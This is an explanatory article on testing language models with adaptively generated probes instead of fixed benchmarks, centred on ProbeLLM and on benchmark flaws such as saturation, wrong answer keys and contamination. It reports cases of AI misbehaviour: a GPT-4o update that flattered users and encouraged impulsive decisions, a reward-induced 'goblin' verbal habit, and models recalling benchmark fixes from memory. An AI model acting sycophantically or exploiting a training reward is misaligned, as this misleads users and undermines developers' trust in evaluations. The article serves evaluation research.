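# Testing language models with inputs generated from any prompt instead of a fixed benchmark

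## What does it mean to test a model without a fixed benchmark?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes a response to text a person gives it. Researchers, companies and governments mostly measure these models with static benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks whose wording and scoring rules are fixed before any model takes the test. Every model therefore gets the same questions. In benchmark-agnostic probing, a program writes new tests from starting prompts, which may come from a benchmark, a developer's own prompts or recorded conversations with users. None of the program's steps for building tests are designed for one particular benchmark, and it is meant to find mistakes that no benchmark author thought to look for.

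### The parts of a test

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of 15,908 exam-style questions on 57 subjects, now known as MMLU. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100, and offers the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The question and its options are the input, the model being tested is the target model, and its output is the response. The reference answer, stored with the question, is option B, 76. Checking the response requires no judgement. The scoring program finds which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability, and marks the response correct if that letter is B. The score is the share of questions the model gets right, and random guessing earns about 25%.

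Now suppose that a second language model, the generator, takes this item as its seed, the material from which it writes something new. It might write, "A machine issues tickets numbered 25 to 100 but skips every multiple of 7. How many tickets does it issue?" Nobody has an answer key for that question, so the generator also has to supply a reference answer. It can do this safely by running a few lines of code that count the tickets (76 numbers minus 11 multiples of 7 is 65). The target model replies in prose, perhaps with a page of working, and a third model, the judge, reads the reply and decides whether its answer is 65. The test has the same parts as before, but the reference answer and the verdict now come from models that can be wrong.

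Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, put this into a short formula. Let x be the input, f(x) the target model's response and y\*(x) the reference answer. A verifier V returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. The input x is a failure case exactly when

V(f(x), y\*(x)) = 0.

With this formula, the program can record a failure even though the target model answered correctly, if y\* is wrong or V misjudges the response. The code page for *ProbeLLM* lists separate settings for the generator, the target and the judge. Its worked example uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the questions, GPT-4o-mini as the target and GPT-4.1 as the judge. In the paper's main experiments, GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the responses.

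### Four ways to arrange the questions

MMLU is a fixed set of questions, which makes it easy to compare models over time. For example, anyone can compare a later model's score with the 43.9% that the largest GPT-3 model scored in 2020.

A set refreshed on a schedule gives up some of this to limit contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, which inflates scores. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) replaces about a sixth of its roughly 1,000 questions each month, so the whole benchmark turns over in about six months. (*Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, gives the same figures.) *LiveBench* holds new questions back from publication for a month and includes only questions with an objectively correct answer, so it doesn't need a judge to score responses. It tends to replace the oldest tasks and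 those that are easiest for current models. Results therefore influence later questions, but every model tested in a given month gets the same set.

Researchers can also run a generator once and keep its output as a fixed test set. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had a group of cooperating models write problems from reference material such as textbooks. They released the problems as three benchmarks, on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance, and tested 12 models on them. Expert reviewers found a lower rate of wrong reference answers than in MMLU. These benchmarks are still static, so they will age like any others unless someone runs the generator again.

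Adaptive generation for one target model is the method least like MMLU. The program chooses each new question based on how that model has done so far. Huang and colleagues write the next test as a draw from π(· | H), where H is the record of all earlier tests and their outcomes and π is the rule for choosing. Two target models that start from the same seeds soon get different questions, so their scores are hard to compare. But the method suits a developer who wants to know what is wrong with one model. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue for it in *AutoDetect* on the grounds that benchmarks are poor at exposing flaws peculiar to a single model, because benchmark authors write their questions to rank many models, without regard to any one model's responses.

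Researchers developed adaptive, machine-written tests in stages. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering. Their tool, CheckList, combines linguistic abilities, such as negation, with three types of test and fills in sentence templates to make test cases in bulk, though people still decide what to test. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people write examples to fool the target model and other people check them, with each new round starting from the best models of the day. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the human writers with a language model and used a classifier to pick out the target's harmful responses. They presented this as one of many tools needed to find harms. AutoDetect then extended the approach beyond safety to instruction-following,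 mathematics and coding. Given a task description, one model lists topics, another writes questions and adjusts them to the target's earlier scores, and a third checks the worst responses for hints of further weaknesses.

### A loosely used term

Adaptive testing need not be benchmark-agnostic, but the two are easy to confuse because "benchmark-agnostic" has no settled meaning. Huang and colleagues define it in a footnote to mean that their program, ProbeLLM, has no construction procedure specific to any benchmark. ProbeLLM uses benchmarks "only as an optional source of seed queries", and users can supply any prompts instead. This definition covers only how the program is built, and the choice of seeds may well still affect what it finds.

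The evidence also covers less than the definition does. According to its code page, *ProbeLLM* works with any user-provided prompts, but the quick-start example loads five benchmarks, and the same five supplied the seeds for the paper's main results. These benchmarks vary in form: MMLU has four-option questions, for example, while MBPP has short programming tasks with unit tests. The experiments therefore show that one program can handle several formats, but not how well it works on a developer's own prompts.

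In an appendix, Huang and colleagues compare ProbeLLM with six other methods. One column of the comparison is headed "Benchmark-Agnostic", but here the term means that the evaluation is independent of fixed, publicly available benchmarks. ProbeLLM has a tick in this column, although its main experiments all began from public benchmarks. Adaptive Distraction, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, also has a tick, which contradicts the accompanying text's description of its test cases as "closely coupled to existing benchmarks". FACT-AUDIT, a system for testing how well models check facts, has a tick too, although the paper's introduction cites it as an example of a pipeline that is *not* benchmark-agnostic. Those two statements can both be true, because FACT-AUDIT may need no public benchmark and still contain construction steps that work only for fact-checking.

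A testing method can be independent of a fixed benchmark in three ways, and it may have one kind of independence without the others. Independence of seeds means that tests can start from something other than benchmark items. Independence of task format means that new tests need not copy the form of a benchmark's items and answers, such as four options with one correct. Independence of scoring means that responses are judged without relying on a benchmark's answer key.

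*Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Adaptive Distraction, a program that adapts its inputs to the target model but works only on multiple-choice benchmarks. It takes a question with one correct answer and several wrong ones, and searches for plausible but irrelevant text that makes the model choose wrongly when added to the question. The answers stay the same. At each step, the program writes one variant of the question for every wrong option, so it could not work on a prompt without options. On items from four benchmarks, the added text cut accuracy by about 45% on average.

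Other methods fall in between. *ArenaBencher* (2025) gives its generator the benchmark's name and goal and tells it to keep the same format, so the questions and reference answers are new but nearly everything else stays the same. *AutoBench* (2025), by contrast, uses no benchmark items. It samples a topic and a difficulty level, has a model write a task, has all the models answer it, and then has all of them grade all the answers. The drawback is that every score depends on the opinions of the models being tested.

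| Method | Starting material | Format of new tests | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Distraction, Huang and colleagues | Multiple-choice benchmark items | Same question and options, with text added | The benchmark's own answer |
| *ArenaBencher* | Benchmark items | Same as the original item | A newly written reference answer |
| *AutoBench* | A sampled topic and difficulty | Set by the program's own instructions | Grades from the competing models |
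| AutoDetect, Cheng and colleagues | A description of a task | Set by the program's own instructions | GPT-4's reference answer and a judge |
| ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues | Benchmark items or a user's prompts | Any question with a checkable answer | A new reference answer and a judge |

Scoring is the hardest of the three to do without a benchmark, because a benchmark comes with an answer key that people have checked. When three annotators checked 150 of AutoDetect's tests, they judged 87.3% of the reference answers correct, which leaves roughly one in eight wrong. For some tests, Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the need for a reference answer by comparing two outputs from the same program. If a program rates a customer's complaint about an airline as positive or negative, its rating should stay the same when a place name in the complaint is changed. ProbeLLM's generator instead establishes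 its answers by looking for evidence on the web or running code, and Huang and colleagues confine it to questions with well-defined answers. That restriction is sensible, but it excludes much of what people ask language models for, such as help with a difficult letter, where there is no reference answer.

### Failure cases, failure modes and how common they are

One of ProbeLLM's generated tests asked the target model to design a database for a public library and to explain how the design avoids inconsistent updates. The model set up a separate table of authors, and a further table linking authors to books, which is the standard way to store each author's name only once. It then put an author column in the table of books as well, so that a change of name would have to be made in two places. This single wrong response is a failure case. Huang and colleagues grouped it with similar ones and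 had a language model describe what they shared: the target produces designs that look like familiar templates and then breaks the rules those templates exist to enforce, by duplicating data or by writing constraints that most database systems reject. That recurring pattern, with a common mechanism behind it, is a failure mode. A developer can do more with the mode than with the case, since correcting one library database leaves the habit in place. (The example also strains the restriction to well-defined answers, because a library database has many acceptable designs and the judge must do more than match a reference.)

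A developer cannot learn from cases or modes how often users will run into the problem. A program that picks questions the model is likely to get wrong cannot measure a failure's prevalence, which is its share of real interactions. The error rates that Huang and colleagues report are shares of the generated questions, so they do not estimate how often a model misleads its users. They also depend heavily on which model wrote the questions. With seeds from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, GPT-5.2 got 28% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated them and 59% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Some of the gap may come from faulty questions or reference answers by Llama, the weaker generator.

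For some purposes this is no loss. Kiela and colleagues argue that the worst case is far more interesting than the average case for systems that do critical work, and someone repairing a model needs examples of its errors before an error rate. Still, government guidance on evaluation separates finding failures from measuring average performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by public bodies from ten members including the United States, Japan and the European Union, covers the use of existing, automatically graded tests. It leaves out red-team testing, the adversarial search for vulnerabilities, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments, the US standards institute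 NIST likewise acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Benchmark-agnostic probing is graded automatically, like a benchmark, and shares much of red-teaming's purpose. To measure a propensity, an evaluator needs a sample that resembles what users actually ask.

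## Why do fixed benchmarks miss weaknesses that appear later or in new domains?

A fixed benchmark exposes a weakness only if some item tests for it, the model fails that item, and the scoring records the failure correctly. Each of these conditions can go unmet. Models improve until they fail few items, or are trained on the answers. Some answer keys are wrong, and some subjects have no items. Developers also keep changing their models after a benchmark is finished, and a change can introduce behaviour that no existing test measures.

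### Too few failures to learn from

Suppose a model scores 97% on a 1,000-item benchmark, which leaves 30 failures. If 20 of those items have wrong answer keys and the model answered them correctly, only 10 real failures remain. Ten failures spread across all the benchmark's subjects are rarely enough to identify a failure mode.

The score is also less precise than it looks. Think of the 1,000 items as a random sample of the questions that the authors could have written. The standard error measures how much a score would vary by chance from one such sample to another. For a score s on n items it is

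SE = √(s(1 − s)/n) = √(0.97 × 0.03/1,000) ≈ 0.0054,

or about 0.5 percentage points. Now let a second model score 98%. The standard error of the gap between the two is about 0.7 points, and evaluators usually want a gap of about twice its standard error before they treat it as real. One point falls short of that.

An evaluator who keeps the results for each item can learn more, because only the items on which the models disagree help show which is better. Wrong answer keys aside, if the second model gets 10 items right that the first got wrong, and loses none, luck would produce a split that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. If it gains 20 and loses 10, the gap is still one point, but luck would produce a split that uneven about 10% of the time. With 20 wrong keys in the benchmark, a model that answered every question correctly would score 98%, so a model that scores 99% has matched at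 least 10 wrong answers, which memorization explains better than skill does.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one they took the gap Δ between the best and fifth-best scores, divided it by its standard error, and computed

S = exp(−(Δ/SE)²),

which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks into the noise. On this index 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning 0.7 or more. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated.

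The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index adjusts for benchmark size. Akhtar and colleagues replace n in the standard error with its square root so that very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated on size alone. If the best and fifth-best scores on the 1,000-item benchmark were 98% and 97%, the index would be 0.94 (very high saturation) with the square root and 0.13 (low) with n. When they compared the two versions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, but the order of the benchmarks changed little, so the order is better evidence than the count. They also conclude that keeping a test set private does not prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the question.

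Akhtar and colleagues point out that a valid benchmark can saturate, with the leading models scoring close together near the top, because those models have mastered the skill it tests. A developer can then learn little more from the benchmark about where those models still fail.

Older coding benchmarks already expose few weaknesses that models share. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models on 865 programming tasks from four benchmarks and looked for tasks that all six failed. HumanEval and MBPP, two early sets of short Python problems, supplied 542 of the tasks but only three of the shared failures. In one of these, the task was to decide whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair, and every model treated it as the more familiar problem of checking whether brackets balance. That could well be a failure mode, but a developer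 who wanted more examples would have had to write them, since the benchmark had no others.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

The other 111 shared failures came from two harder benchmarks, with 76 from BigCodeBench-Hard. Sharifloo and colleagues found that many BigCodeBench-Hard failures occurred because the prompts left out details that the tests required, such as particular column names in an output file. Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest model on HumanEval and MBPP but had the fewest failures on BigCodeBench-Hard, often because it took the prompts literally. Claude Sonnet 4 failed a task about scanning a range of network addresses because it followed convention and skipped two addresses with special uses.

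As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but errors in a benchmark's answer key remain, so faulty items account for a growing share of the failures. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), physicists audited the apparent errors of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, on six physics benchmarks. For four of the six, they audited only questions on which graders had rejected all of the model's attempts. The physicists attributed 194 of the 308 apparent errors to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model.

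| Benchmark | Faulty question or answer key | Correct answer marked wrong | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | Not available | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Not available | 2 |

One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the answer key's √6P/18, but it received no credit because the grading program compares the structure of the two expressions. After the physicists corrected such errors, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics (the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts) and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt. The scores before and after cover slightly different sets of questions, because the physicists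 dropped items they could not repair or, on some benchmarks, all the faulty ones.

After setting the faults aside, the auditors could look at real weaknesses. In all four attempts at one question, the model correctly found three quantities, 48, 16 and 128, but reported the sum of their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. Ansari and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern, in which the model does the physics correctly but returns a different quantity from the one requested. However, they had only 45 persistently missed questions to examine across all six benchmarks, so the evidence for any one pattern is limited.

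Few benchmark authors can afford to have physicists check every item. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use statistics to choose which items deserve a check. They start from the assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's total score sums up its ability. It follows that the probability that model i answers item j correctly has the form

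P = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ),

where θ is the model's ability, z is the item's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. If this holds, models that do well on one item should tend to do well on all the others. An item that strong models fail and weak models pass breaks the pattern, so it goes to an expert.

The experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks and confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. This rate covers only suspicious items, so it is weak evidence of how many items are flawed in a whole benchmark. In a question about the price of popsicles, the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread the numeral seven as three, which removed the right answer from the options. Such errors can change how models rank. An earlier count found that about 5% of the items in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics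 problems, were invalid, and revising them moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

This method could make unfamiliar weaknesses harder to find. Truong and colleagues show that when a benchmark tests more than one skill, a sound question can also correlate poorly with the rest. Deleting every flagged question without reading it would remove good questions about unusual skills along with the broken ones, leaving a benchmark with fewer errors but narrower coverage. Their procedure avoids this by having a person decide whether to remove each flagged question.

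### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model edits the code, and then a program runs tests the model has not seen. OpenAI, which curated the set in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended that other developers stop too.

One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

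The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter that the task does not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling the software release in which the project's developers added that parameter. OpenAI then set GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach in the light of their replies, while a judge rated how much they gave away. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task description and the original fix word for word. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced parts of fixes from short hints. (OpenAI used adaptive search here to find out what had gone wrong with a static benchmark.)

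OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline with human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and a team of engineers judged 249 broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The company withdrew its recommendation on July 8, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). Some of the faults had helped the models. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Like contamination, such tests lead the benchmark to record a success where the model may have a weakness.

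Removing exact copies of test items from the training data can leave semantic duplicates, which contain the same task in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. It also found that training on duplicates of some of a benchmark's items can raise a model's accuracy on the benchmark's other items, but mostly not on related benchmarks. The resulting score can therefore overstate how well the model will do in a new domain.

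Contamination also affects base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) covers 20 benchmarks and finds that some base models can reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Without credit for the leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and their ranking changed. Other researchers build on these public models and may inherit the problem without training on any test themselves.

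### Subjects with no items

A benchmark with no errors or leaks can still lack items on the subject that matters. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to one concept, which another program labels. For each concept, the method adds up how strongly the feature responds to a benchmark's items and divides the total by the average over all concepts. A value of 1 means average coverage, and a value near 0 means the benchmark barely covers the concept.

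They applied this to ten benchmarks using Llama 3.1 8B and found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, that were missing from all ten. One was labeled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", and others concerned regulation and legal compliance. English Premier League football was among the best-covered subjects. In a separate analysis of other benchmarks, they found little about compilers or computer security in SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. They also found gaps in MMLU's coverage of history, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

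Nine of the ten benchmarks each lacked at least 30% of all concepts, but some of these gaps do not matter, since a mathematics benchmark does not need to cover football. When Bohacek and colleagues counted only the concepts that a model judged relevant to each benchmark, the share missing ranged from about 5% to 35%. Even a relevant missing concept is only untested, and the model may handle it well. The method lists only concepts that the model already represents internally, so it will not find gaps in subjects that are new to the model.

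Benchmark questions on a subject do little to reveal a model's weakness in it if evaluators report only the average score. Bohacek and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model scored 54% overall on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, but from 27% to 74% depending on the topic.

### Errors that move when the model changes

Suppose that a developer updates the model that scored 97%. The new version gets 15 of the 30 failed items right and gets 15 others wrong that the old version had answered correctly. The score is still 97%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these newly wrong answers negative flips, and measures them with the negative flip rate,

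NFR = Pr(new version wrong | old version right),

which here is 15/970, or about 1.5%. A user who relied on one of those 15 answers finds that the model has got worse. The evidence is in the benchmark results all along, but a developer has to compare the versions item by item to see it. If the new errors fall on a subject with no items, even that comparison will not help.

A model's responses can also change without any retraining. In August 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models began degrading some responses, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One fault sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

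The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If someone had run a 1,000-item benchmark through the public service then, about eight items would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the misrouting had made the model fail all eight, the score would have dropped by only 0.8 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance when the standard error is 0.5. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%, and a benchmark run on the live service might well have shown the problem. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

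Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the product. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the tool kept losing the reasons for what it was doing. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep responses short, after several weeks of testing had shown no decline on its chosen evaluations. Engineers investigating the complaints later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

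### Behaviour that nobody was scoring

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts that the company runs before a release. The small group of users who tried it in A/B tests also appeared to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the good test results. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines for model behaviour already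 discouraged sycophancy.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Users can prefer a response because it is agreeable, so a test of what they like may reward the behaviour it is meant to catch. OpenAI had used the same kind of evidence in training, where the update added a reward for responses that got a thumbs-up, and it believes that this contributed to the problem. Its tests were also weakest in a new domain of use. OpenAI writes that many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

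The second case is less serious and harder to test for. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's metaphors asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model had not failed any evaluation. A single "little goblin" in an answer does no harm, so a judge reading one response at a time would have had little reason to object.

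The habit grew in later models, and a second investigation found the cause. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. During training, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had tended to score responses higher when they mentioned creatures, and the habit had spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit.

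### Which of these would a better fixed test have caught?

Defenders of fixed benchmarks can point out that most of these failures are easy to test for once someone has described them. OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters. A missing test is a reason to write one, and the developer can then run it on every future version to check whether a repaired fault has returned.

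This defence holds for some of the incidents. A broader fixed suite detected the harm from Claude Code's instruction to be brief, and would have done so before release if Anthropic had run it then. Sycophancy was a known category with a written rule against it, so a test was possible, but it might not have been broad enough. A set of questions designed to catch flattery could easily have left out a user in distress who is about to make an impulsive decision. Anthropic's evaluations had shown slightly worse results at the lower reasoning setting, so that incident was not a testing failure. The company accepted the loss in exchange for speed, which it later called the wrong tradeoff.

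A fixed test could have caught the bug in idle sessions only if its author had thought to leave a session alone for an hour, resume it and continue for several turns. The change that introduced it passed human and automated code review, unit tests and Anthropic's own everyday use of the tool. Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and its surrounding context to review, and the model found the bug without a test written for that situation.

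Nobody would have written a goblin test in advance. Someone had to read the responses without a category in mind and notice something strange. Fixed prompts could still have helped if a developer had given two versions of a model the same few thousand prompts and listed every word whose frequency had jumped. "Goblin" might have appeared on that list before anyone had thought of goblins. The obstacle was the fixed scoring, which checked responses only for faults that somebody had already named.

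In the sycophancy case, OpenAI's testers were the first to suspect a problem, but the company overruled them. In the other cases, investigations began after users complained, when the fault was already in the product.

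## How does a program turn seed prompts into a search for failures?

A developer who wants to find a model's faults before users do needs new questions, but there are too many possible questions to try them all. ProbeLLM, the program by Huang and colleagues, searches for them using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used by programs that play the board game Go. A Go program spends most of its limited time on moves that have worked well so far, and some of it on moves it has barely examined. ProbeLLM does the same with questions, counting a question as successful when the target model gets it wrong.

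Suppose one seed is the question "What date is 14 days after 20 February 2024?" The reference answer is 5 March, because 2024 was a leap year, but the target outputs 6 March.

### Starting from known failures

ProbeLLM first tests the target on seeds until it finds a set number of failures, n. Each failure becomes a starting node. A node records one test: the question, the reference answer, the target's response and whether that response was wrong. The leap-year question becomes a starting node because the target failed it. If the target had correctly answered 5 March, ProbeLLM would have moved on to the next seed.

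The seeds therefore need known answers, and the target has to get some of them wrong. Huang and colleagues call seeds optional on the code page, but ProbeLLM's *Custom Datasets Guide* requires a user who adds a dataset to name the fields that hold the question and the answer. The program skips any item with an empty answer. A company's log of customer requests has no answer field, so the program would use none of it.

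The two descriptions are compatible if "optional" means only that a developer can replace the benchmark with other questions that have answers. ProbeLLM has a component that finds reference answers for the questions it writes. Using it on unanswered seeds might take little work, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

Finding enough failures also gets harder as models improve. A target that fails 3% of a benchmark has to answer about 167 seeds, on average, before ProbeLLM has five failures. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer can be marked as a failure and become a starting node, and the search then uses part of its budget exploring a weakness that doesn't exist.

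In the experiments, Huang and colleagues gave every target the same initial sample from each benchmark. Models fail different questions, so the searches still began from different nodes.

### Two ways to write the next test

ProbeLLM runs two kinds of search, Micro and Macro, and adds each starting node to both. Every new test becomes a child of an existing node, so each search grows into a tree.

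Micro makes small changes to one question. From the leap-year seed, it could generate "Which date falls two weeks after 20 February 2024?", which has the same answer, or "What date is 10 days after 25 February 2028?", which has a new answer, 6 March. Huang and colleagues describe both kinds of change, mentioning swapped names or attributes in the main text and requiring in an appendix that rewordings keep the original meaning. A failure on the reworded question suggests that the original wording did not cause the error, and a failure on the 2028 question suggests that the problem extends beyond one date.

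The examples in the *Core Concepts* section of ProbeLLM's documentation all reword the seed question. A question about the capital of France becomes "Name the capital city of France" or a choice between Berlin, Paris and Rome. Twenty failures on versions of that question would reveal only one missing fact.

Macro looks for new topics. It represents each question by an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the program sorts the questions tried so far into K groups by their embeddings and picks the question nearest the centre of each group. The generator receives these questions with an instruction to write about something else. If the groups concern dates, chemical formulas and short Python functions, it might write a question about which river flows through both Vienna and Budapest.

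ProbeLLM's *MCTS Search Engine*, the documentation of the search code, describes a slightly different procedure. The program picks five examples using greedy k-center, which starts with one question and repeatedly adds the question farthest from all those already picked. This tends to select unusual questions, whereas the paper's version selects typical ones. The documented version also draws its examples only from failures, so the generator isn't shown which topics the target has done well on. If the target had answered ten astronomy questions correctly and none incorrectly, the generator could easily write an eleventh.

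How far Macro moves from the topics already covered also depends on the generator. In the documentation's example, a search that has covered kinematics, thermodynamics and optics moves on to quantum entanglement and astrophysics. These topics are new but still within physics, so a developer whose customers ask about tenancy law would still have no relevant questions.

### Writing a question and checking its answer

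A new question needs a new reference answer unless it rewords an old question. ProbeLLM has three built-in tools for this work, and a language model selects which to use for each question. ProbeLLM's *Tool System (MCP-Based)* and the paper describe the tools' limits.

| Tool | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Runs code to compute or check an answer | Six seconds per run, standard library only, up to three attempts at repair |
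| Web search | Returns an answer with quoted passages and their sources | Depends on the pages it finds |
| Rewording | Rephrases a question or turns it into a multiple-choice or true-or-false item | Must keep the meaning, so it inherits any error in the original answer |

For the 2028 question, the model would use Python. A few lines of code add ten days to 25 February 2028 and print 6 March. If the code crashes, the generator receives the error message and can try again. After three failed retries, ProbeLLM discards the question without counting it against the budget. For the river question, the model would use web search and give the answer, the Danube, with a quotation from a page that supports it.

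A language model also checks whether each new question is valid. Another step rejects answers that are empty or only repeat formatting instructions, and the program stores the answering model's confidence in its own answer, from 0 to 1. The target then gets the question, and a judge compares its response with the reference answer. The judge has to be strict about facts and lenient about wording, so it should accept "March 6th" even if the reference answer writes the same date differently.

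Running code protects against bad arithmetic, but the generator can still misread the question. Suppose that it writes, "A 14-day course starts on 20 February 2024. What is its last day?" The start date counts as the first day, so the answer is 4 March. If the generator's code adds 14 days to the start date, it runs without an error and prints 5 March. When the target answers 4 March, the judge finds a mismatch, and ProbeLLM records the generator's mistake as a failure by the target. A second check by the same model may not help, since it can misread the question in the same way. When people reviewed a sample of the generated tests, they judged about 94% of the reference answers correct.

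Web search has a similar weakness on questions about popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, because pages that repeat a misconception can be easier to find than pages that correct it. Quoted evidence at least lets a person see where an answer came from.

ProbeLLM's Python tool can use only the standard library, which also limits what ProbeLLM can verify. For example, it cannot run code that uses numpy, a package that much scientific programming depends on. Users can add their own tools without changing the search code, as Huang and colleagues demonstrate with a chemistry tool that converts a molecule's text notation into a standard form. The search is general, but developers in specialised fields may have to build their own tools for checking answers.

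### Choosing where to search next

After each test, ProbeLLM has to decide whether the next one should come from Macro or Micro, and which node in that search's tree it should extend. It makes both decisions with the same formula. For a node v whose parent is u, the score is

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β√(ln N(u)/N(v)).

Each time the search passes through a node v, it produces one test. N(v) is the number of these passes, and E(v) is the number of tests that the target failed. The first term is the failure rate so far. The second is a bonus for rarely tried nodes, scaled by the constant β. It shrinks as N(v) grows and rises slowly as the search visits the parent's other children. ProbeLLM picks the node with the highest score.

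Suppose that ProbeLLM has run 20 tests and β is 1. Macro wrote 14 of them and the target failed 7. Micro wrote 6 and the target failed 2. The scores are

Macro: 7/14 + √(ln 20/14) ≈ 0.50 + 0.46 = 0.96

Micro: 2/6 + √(ln 20/6) ≈ 0.33 + 0.71 = 1.04.

ProbeLLM picks Micro despite its lower failure rate. Six tests are too few to be confident that Micro is the worse choice, and the bonus accounts for that uncertainty. With β below about 0.68, the same figures would favour Macro. ProbeLLM's default β is 1.414 (the square root of 2), which gives even more weight to nodes with few visits.

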